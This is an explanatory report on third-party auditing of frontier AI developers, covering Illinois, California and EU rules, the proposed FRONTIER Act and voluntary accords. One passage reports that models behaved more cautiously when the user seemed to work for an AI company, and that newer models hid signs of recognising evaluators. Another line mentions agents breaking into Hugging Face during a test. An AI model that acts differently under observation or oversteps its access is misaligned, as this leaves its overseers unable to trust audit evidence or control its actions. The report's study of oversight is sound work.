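# Third-party auditing of frontier AI developers and how its findings can be enforced

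## What is an audit of a frontier AI developer, and why is one wanted?

An audit of a frontier AI developer is an independent check of the company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. The auditor uses information that the public cannot see and reports a conclusion. Other industries have long had similar checks. Accountants examine companies' books, and independent laboratories test the batteries in vacuum cleaners. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the AI field as of December 2025 and concluded that auditing, as the paper defines it, did not yet exist, though it counted a few outside reviews as early steps.

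### The basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Training sets the values of a very large collection of numbers, called the model's weights. Training and running a model require chips and data-centre capacity, known as compute, which many developers rent from cloud companies. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model.

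Most customers never have access to the weights. Their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface) to the model, which stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Some developers instead publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models.

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the most capable level. Brundage and colleagues include companies whose models perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, because capability bears most directly on risk. Laws use training compute and company revenue, which are easier to measure. Several leading developers have written a safety framework, which *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes as a document outlining how the company manages the safety and security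 of its most advanced models. A typical framework names the dangers the company will test for and the protections it will apply. Many of the things an auditor checks are promises made in these frameworks.

### How an audit differs from a test, a certificate and an inspection

Suppose a developer announces that its model "cannot give serious help with a cyberattack". This could mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but the developer has trained it to refuse. In the second case, the claim is really about how well the refusals hold. The developer also hasn't said what counts as serious help. Several kinds of outsiders could investigate the claim, and they would reach quite different answers.

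An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give the model a set of hacking problems and report how many it solved, ideally using a version without the trained refusals, because refusals can mask the model's skill. The result applies to one version of the model under one set of conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, warned in KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make such results informative outside the test setting.

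In *red-teaming*, people play the attacker and try every trick they can think of to get the forbidden help out of the model. If they succeed, the claim is false. A failed attempt shows only that this team couldn't do it in the time it had, and a more skilled team might still succeed.

*Certification* is a pass-or-fail judgment of a product against a written standard. If the product passes, the certifier lets its maker display a mark, as Underwriters Laboratories does for electrical goods. To certify the cyberattack claim, a certifier would first need a standard for how much help is too much, and the field has not agreed on one.

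In a *government inspection*, inspectors use legal powers to check whether a company has done what the statute requires. If the statute only obliges developers to publish their test results honestly, a company could pass even if its model is very good at hacking.

An auditor would take the test scores and the red team's transcripts as evidence, and then ask questions that testing the model cannot answer. Do customers now use the same version that the testers saw? Did staff set the threshold for "serious help" before or after they saw the scores? Did anyone leave out a bad result? Does the company run a copy without refusals internally, and could someone steal the weights? To answer these, the auditor needs logs, internal documents and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organisation because risk also comes from a company's hardware and its decision-making.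 A sound test of the model can therefore still support the wrong conclusion about the company.

Under their definition, the auditor should check the company's claims and also compare its practices with outside standards, such as applicable law and industry best practice, because a company can make claims too trivial to fail. Their example of such a claim is "We thought about safety before deploying this system."

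Who does the checking also matters. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, calls an organisation's audit of itself a first-party audit, an audit by a customer or another interested party a second-party audit, and an audit by an independent outside organisation a third-party audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out how an in-house team could carry out first-party audits to give a developer's board assurance about its risk management. That may be useful to the board, but outsiders still have only the company's word. Some outsiders whom developers hire do not act as auditors either. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, describes assessors who supply specialist knowledge or extra staff during busy periods of testing, which is more about helping the developer run its own tests than about checking a safety claim.

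In everyday use, all these words are interchangeable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses "third-party AI assessment" for all of them, and Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement of a model or of the organisation behind it. Because of this loose usage, a developer that lets outsiders test its model for a few days can tell the public that it has had an audit, and few readers will know what the testing left out.

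### Who takes part, and what happens to a claim

The developer makes the claim and holds nearly all of the evidence about it, which the auditor examines. An accrediting body decides who is competent and independent enough to audit, and can withdraw recognition from an auditor that does poor work. (In California law, an AI auditor recognized by the state is called an independent verification organization, or IVO.) A regulator sets minimum rules and punishes those who break them. Compute providers, which rent out chips and data centres, take no part in the examination, but they may play a part in punishing a developer because it cannot train or serve its models without compute. Customers rely on the auditor's conclusion, and they lose their service if a sanction makes the model unavailable.

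An audit changes little unless its findings have consequences. In the cyberattack example, the developer publishes its claim alongside a new model. The auditor gathers evidence and might find that a patient attacker can get past the model's refusals. The developer might dispute the finding, arguing that the auditor tested an old version or that the model's help was no better than what a search engine would have turned up. Somebody then has to settle the dispute. If the finding stands, a remedy should follow, perhaps a repair to the safeguards, a correction of the public claim, or a fine. If the developer will not comply, somebody needs the power to enforce the remedy, which in the extreme could mean cutting off the developer's compute or its customers' access to the model.

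Most of the work so far has gone into the beginning of this chain. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors mainly test what models can do and how they tend to behave, and give comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk. For the long run, they propose that private auditors examine the companies while governments set the requirements, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones. They argue that governments have trouble hiring and keeping the necessary specialists. They also see a danger in governments doing the audits themselves, because this would add to the power the state will already have from regulating AI and using it for national security.

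### The case for auditing

Publishing everything for anyone to check would be a poor way to resolve distrust of AI developers, because many of their secrets are legitimate. A developer that explained in detail how its model might contribute to a biological weapon would help anyone who wanted to build one, and a full account of its safeguards would help people get round them. Developers also have ordinary trade secrets to protect. Testing the public product isn't enough either, because some models run only inside the company or go only to selected customers. An auditor with a duty of confidentiality can read material that should not be made public and then tell the public whether the developer's claims hold. Financial auditors and penetration testers (people whom companies pay to break into their computer systems) already work on such terms.

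Without an auditor, the company assesses its own work. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence described the standard practice as one in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". This can go wrong even if nobody lies, because a safety team that faces a launch date has reasons to accept a narrow test, and colleagues who have worked together for years tend to share blind spots. Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against too much self-certification.

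There is some evidence that outsiders catch problems that insiders miss. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and identified safety problems that the developers then fixed. These were government tests of models, not audits of companies, so they support only the modest conclusion that outsiders with early access find real faults.

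The economic argument is more speculative but I think it deserves weight.

The economic case for audits rests more on analogy with other industries than on evidence from AI so far. Safety work costs money, and a careless developer can publish the same assurances as a careful one. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, the careful developer bears the cost and gets nothing in return. A credible audit would show buyers the difference, so that each hospital or ministry would not have to investigate the model itself. Insurers could use the same information to set their prices. These benefits depend on wide participation, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, because a developer that volunteers alone pays for an audit while its rivals do not.

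### The main doubts

Audit methods are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told KPBS that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively, and that results get less accurate as systems grow more complex.

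Models may also behave differently when they face a tester. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models reasoned longer and more critically and gave more cautious answers. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but the researchers could no longer see this in newer models. This weakens the evidence an audit can provide for the cyberattack claim, because a model that behaves well with an auditor may behave differently with a criminal.

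Testing still has some value. Mallen, though cautious, thinks evaluations have produced fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Auditors can also draw on documents and people. But more material does not help by itself. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

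Qualified auditors are scarce. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and people qualified for those roles can usually earn far more at the developers. The few organisations that exist also have little bargaining power. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

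The most serious doubt about audits is that a bad one may be worse than none, because it makes people less careful. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares IVOs with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks bundled loans together and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If an analyst hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient agency. Being strict would have lost an agency customers immediately, while any penalty for an inflated rating was years away and never threatened the agency's survival. Audits can also fail unnoticed if they cover too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

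Scholl's comparison with the rating agencies is strongest as an argument against a market in which the audited company picks and pays its auditor. Supporters of auditing see that danger too, and Brundage and colleagues call for other ways of paying auditors and for a body that audits them. Licensing alone will not remove the danger, because the rating agencies had government recognition as well. The penalty for lax auditing would have to come soon enough, and be large enough, to outweigh the business an auditor would lose by being strict.

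### From voluntary tests to legislation

Outside checks on AI developers began as voluntary commitments. Many developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, which included pledges to support outside red-teaming and third-party evaluation. California went further in 2025 by passing Senate Bill 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the law's logic: companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims.

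In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for audits but does not carry them out. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts", he said of the developers (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared the same day, with co-authors from many of the organisations that already test models. It gave the field a common vocabulary, including four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves, and listed things to build, including an accreditation programme. Some of AVERI's backers have an interest in the outcome. Its early funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance firm that writes standards auditors could check against.

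Legislators acted within months. Virginia ordered a formal study of the IVO model in April and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. In July, Illinois enacted a law requiring audits. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and auditing became a national political issue. In September, California's governor signed one law on standards for IVOs and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require an independent organisation to judge whether a large developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough. OpenAI supports that requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure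 that would require independent audits of AI models*.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an accord that includes a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not specify what an auditor must test. California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit.

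## Who has to be audited today?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers, but none requires an audit in 2026. Illinois will require one from 1 January 2028. California and New York require developers to publish information about their safety practices, but not to hire anyone to check it. A bill in Congress would go further than Illinois. Several of the largest companies have voluntarily promised to accept outside auditors or evaluators.

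### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report serious incidents to the state from that date, but the audit duty begins a year later. Summaries of the law give different start dates, perhaps because its duties begin at different times.

The audit duty applies to any "large frontier developer", a company that meets two conditions. It must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. It and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would be exempt, however capable its model was. A company that meets both conditions after the start date has 90 days before the duty applies.

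The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains most of the safety duties. The central duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that its own staff use. The company must also publish a report with each new model and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor has grounds to examine the company's public statements as well as its framework.

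The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A company could therefore pass its audit even if its model regularly gave people harmful medical advice.

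The audit also covers only whether the company complies with its framework, not whether the framework is adequate. Suppose a framework commits the company to delay a release if the model scores above 80% on a test of biological-weapons knowledge. The auditor can check whether staff ran the test and respected the limit. But if 80% is far too lenient, the auditor has no explicit duty to object, and the Act calls only for recommendations on how the company can comply better. Outside standards may help a little, because the framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. A lenient limit would be harder to defend once good standards existed.

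The first auditors may not have much to examine, because the duty to follow a published framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor. Many developers will already have frameworks, however. The Illinois General Assembly set the date from which companies must hire an auditor each year but no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

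The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The Act mentions materials but not staff, so a developer could cite the wording to refuse an auditor's request for interviews. That would be a serious limitation if Maurice Chiodo is right that auditors mainly need access to people.

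At the end the auditor writes a report that covers:

- whether the company has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations
- the company's internal controls, including whether it has given the senior people in charge of the framework enough authority
- the methods the auditor used and the kinds of information it reviewed
- who took part, and any conflicts of interest they had

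The lead auditor signs the report, which goes to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

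The developer decides what to redact. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. The state might not see everything either, because the same redactions apply when officials ask for access to the report. The Act gives officials no express right to demand an unredacted report, though legislators seem to have expected that officials would sometimes hold one, since another part of the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests.

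The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. A developer that hires no auditor faces a civil penalty.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Ziosi and co-authors credit it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and its own protections against them. When it releases a new model, it must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

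New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also a transparency law that requires no audit. According to *A View from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the audit requirement is the main difference between the Illinois law and the other two. California passed two auditing laws in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires any developer to hire an auditor.

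The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties, which apply whether or not they sign it.

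Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They then pass any reports from those evaluators to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. A company can do without outside evaluators in two cases: if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through a full assessment, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception could be important because qualified auditors are so scarce. The commitment also covers only the evaluation of models, so it leaves out much of what an auditor would ask about the company.

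### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create two separate checks. It uses the same compute threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, but classifies companies by spending as well as revenue.

An annual federal compliance audit would apply to a developer that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Some of these developers would not need an Illinois audit, such as one with $100 million of revenue and $2 billion of AI spending over three years. A company with large revenues from other businesses and relatively little AI spending could need an Illinois audit but not a federal one.

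Much of the wording of this audit matches the Illinois Act, including the contents of the report, the rules on payment and the 30 days for publication. But the federal auditor would have a right of access to personnel and systems as well as documents, which removes the doubt about interviews. The responsible federal official, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would also receive an unredacted copy of anything a developer published with redactions. However, the federal auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own framework. The Illinois auditor's scope is somewhat wider, because Section 10 also covers the reports on new models and the ban on misleading statements.

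Companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to retain an IVO, licensed by the Under Secretary, for a second and more demanding check. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and protections were good enough, which the Illinois audit does not do. Its work would cover models the company uses only internally as well as those it releases.

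Under the bill, protections are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is hard for an auditor to judge. Two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions because one expected more from AI-designed medicines than the other. Each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence, and the Under Secretary must approve them. That approval might make audits somewhat more consistent, but IVOs would still have to weigh a likely benefit against a small chance of disaster.

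The IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. It would send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the government would not have to wait for the company to pass on bad news. The company would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it was doing about any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was adequate. If the IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to issue a supplementary report within seven days. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

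The public would get a redacted version of each regular report within 30 days. Unlike in Illinois, officials who thought the company had removed too much could ask for a review of the redactions.

These audits would take time to set up. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, for example, large developers would have to hire a compliance auditor within a year. The IVO assessments would start later. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence being issued to one with room for a client. If the rules took the full 180 days, that deadline would fall around the end of 2028 at the earliest.

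### Would the federal bill displace state law?

The July text would probably have ended the Illinois audit. Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers related to transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting. This probably covers laws already on the books, since a ban on *enforcing* laws would make little sense if it applied only to future ones, though the word "new" leaves some room for argument. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office took the broad view, saying the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

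This override was already narrower than the one the sponsors first proposed. Their discussion draft of 4 June would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. By July the sponsors had limited it to the catastrophic-risk subjects that the federal rules cover, according to Trahan's office. States kept their authority over matters such as privacy and child safety, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the draft, supported the revised version.

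On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that goes further in the states' favour. It sets minimum federal rules that override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not published the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that, with a floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. The Illinois audit covers more than the federal compliance audit in the July text but gives auditors weaker rights of access. If the revised bill keeps the July provisions, a court could reasonably find either law more protective. It might have to compare them clause by clause, or decide that a company must satisfy both.

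To avoid duplicate audits, the Illinois General Assembly told the state's emergency management agency to designate federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's on auditing and incident reporting and substantially equivalent in how they address catastrophic risk. A developer could then declare that it would comply with Illinois law by following those federal rules. In that case, breaking the federal rules would also violate Illinois law.

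The dispute over federal and state power is partly about cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and that companies need one standard for all 50 states. This argument is weaker for audits, because the companies that would need one are very large. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not, and he opposed any three-year ban on state laws. But he was willing to let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

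The bill has not become law. The House referred it, as H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and it has sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Saxena reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package of AI bills could be ready for a floor vote in December. At the start of December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

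If this bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan will therefore be in the House majority and Obernolte in the minority, so her November revision is a better guide than the July text to what Congress might pass.

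### What the companies have promised

The one-page White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary, although President Trump described it as "morally binding". The six companies that signed it are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and they commit to four layers of checking:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, with controls for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
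2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether staff are fixing the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The fourth layer goes beyond what the Illinois Act requires. Unlike an auditor, directors can overrule a manager who wants to launch on schedule. But the accord does not specify what the committee must do about a serious finding.

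The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standards of independence and no duty to publish results. A signatory could hire a strict auditor and keep a critical report private, hire a lenient auditor, or hire nobody, and outsiders would have trouble telling which it had done. The accord does suggest that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

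Also in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to take embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access. An embedded evaluator could notice what a yearly visit would miss, such as a change to a safety threshold in the week before a launch. However, an evaluator who works so closely with a team may pick up its blind spots. Continuing access also does not by itself make an evaluator's work an audit.

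These promises could still gain some legal force. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, and the annual auditor will check whether they do. The requirement won't cover promises made only in a speech or an accord, but if a company wrote its pledge on embedded evaluators into its framework, breaking it would violate state law. The company could later remove the pledge, but it would have to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

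The table below gives the position in early December 2026.

| Legal status | Measure | Who is covered | What outsiders check | How often | Who sees the result | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | Illinois Act | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million annual revenue | Compliance with Section 10, including the company's own framework | Every year | Developer; state officials and public see a redacted copy | 1 January 2028 |
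| Binding law, no audit duty | California SB 53 | Large developers, with the same thresholds as Illinois | No required check; company discloses its use of outsiders | – | – | In force since January 2026 |
| Binding law, no audit duty | New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No required audit | – | – | 1 January 2027 |
| Voluntary code linked to binding law | EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Model's systemic risks, with two exceptions | As part of a model's risk assessment | AI Office | AI Act duties apply since August 2025 |
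| Bill | FRONTIER Act compliance audit (July text) | Above 10^26 operations, with over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years | Compliance with the company's own framework | Every year | Developer and Under Secretary; public sees a redacted copy | Within a year of enactment |
| Bill | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment (July text) | Above 10^26 operations, with over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in three years | Whether protections against catastrophic risk are adequate | At least every six months | Developer and Under Secretary; public sees a redacted copy | Within a year of the first suitable IVO licence |
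| Promise | White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Whether internal controls work | Not specified | Board committee; no duty to publish | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Promise | Embedded-evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | Company's work, from the inside | Continuing access | No legal duty to publish | Pledged September 2026 |

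## Who may audit, and who checks the auditors?

Before September 2026, no U.S. state regulated who could conduct an AI audit. A firm could call itself an AI auditor without employing anyone who understood AI. California was the first state to change this, according to Mondaq (2026), with one law that requires many auditors to register and another that offers a more demanding, voluntary status. Under both laws, developers still choose and pay their own auditors, and the best evidence from other industries suggests that this does the most damage.

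### Registration, designation and accreditation

To register, an auditor tells officials who it is and how it works. It then appears on a list that customers can check, but nobody has necessarily examined its skill.

Designation is a government's decision that an organisation meets the criteria for a particular role. Officials read an application and can refuse it.

Accreditation is formal recognition by an oversight body that an auditor is competent and independent. The body usually inspects the auditor's files, watches its staff at work and checks again every few years.

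Suppose three former AI engineers set up an audit firm. They could register by filling in a form and paying a fee. To be designated, they would have to persuade officials that their methods were sound and that no client controlled them. An accreditor would also want to see audits they had done, which is a problem because the field is so new that few people have done any.

### California's compulsory register

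From 1 January 2029, California law will require anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in the state to be registered with its Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer has followed the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish would count, but testing a model's hacking skills at the developer's request, for purposes unrelated to state law, probably would not. Much of what outside assessors do for frontier developers today may therefore not require registration.

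An applicant lists the laws it audits under and any accreditations it holds, and describes its procedures. It must also explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. Applicants don't have to pass an examination or have a minimum amount of experience. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, but the agency might not learn that a team lacked them until someone complained.

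The independence rules are more specific:

- An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count as such an interest by itself.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a safeguard it designed for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
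- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

The last rule is weak because, under the final law, an auditor could open job talks with the developer the day after finishing a favourable report. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient even if nobody has mentioned one. An earlier draft, in the California Legislature's *AB 1405*, would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit, but that might have put some of the few qualified people off auditing altogether.

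Auditors must keep their reports and the supporting evidence for at least ten years. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor may not punish employees who do so. The agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This avoids some duplication, since accountants have long worked under independence rules. But a firm that is good at auditing a company's books may not know how to test whether an attacker can get past a model's refusals. Accountants' own code also requires competence, and much will depend on how strictly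 the Board applies that requirement to AI.

The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal's account of a legislative hearing. It warned that a register without standards would lead to audits of questionable quality. The Chamber is right that being on the register is no evidence of quality, but a later regulator could use ten years of retained files to judge auditors.

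### Voluntary designation as an IVO

SB 813 lets the same agency designate an AI auditor as an independent verification organization. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves the detailed criteria to the agency but requires it to consider at least whether the organisation:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable measures and methods for doing so
- has staff with enough technical expertise
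- manages its conflicts of interest
- is free from the audited company's control when it reaches its conclusions

An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. Organizations applying to become IVOs must describe the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. They would do so mainly for their reputation, though a court may also consider an audit if someone sues over harm.

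The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These have to consider six grounds:

1. failure to follow appropriate standards
2. material misrepresentation in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
3. conflicts of interest that impair independence
4. failure to keep adequate documentation
5. conduct that reasonably calls the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
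6. lapses in cybersecurity

The June draft, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), contained only the first five, which were grounds for suspending an auditor's registration. The sixth is a sensible addition, because an auditor that holds a developer's unreleased safety tests or has access to its systems is an obvious target for thieves.

Legislators cut much of the bill before it became law. The original version, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. The June draft would instead have created a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The final law has no commission and no state-written safety standards, so two IVOs could judge the same model by different standards. The agency must convene working groups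 on standards, and these groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology best, but their employers have an interest in standards that are easy to meet.

The law also provides for little supervision of IVOs. Every year an IVO must send the state a summary of its methods and report any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. It does not have to send its audits, and the law does not require the agency to inspect them. An IVO could therefore do careless work for years and keep its designation, as long as it filed its reports properly and nobody complained.

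### Faster deadlines and a call for licensing

On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought the agency's deadlines forward. SB 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to publish the requirements and criteria for IVOs, and the order moved that deadline to 1 May 2027. The agency must complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027 instead of January 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). (Mondaq gives 1 December in one place and 1 May in another.) The ban on unregistered audits still begins in January 2029.

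The order also called for advice on stronger laws. One idea was to place independent monitors inside AI companies to conduct regular audits, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports. Another was to have independent third parties write developers' safety plans, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). But an organisation that wrote a developer's plan would be a poor judge of it, and AB 1405 would bar it from auditing its own work.

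The Government Operations Agency prepared the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, with advice from outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026).

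The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself and put a surcharge on audit fees to pay for CalCompute, a public computing project. If the surcharge were a percentage of the fee, it would tax thorough audits more heavily than quick ones.

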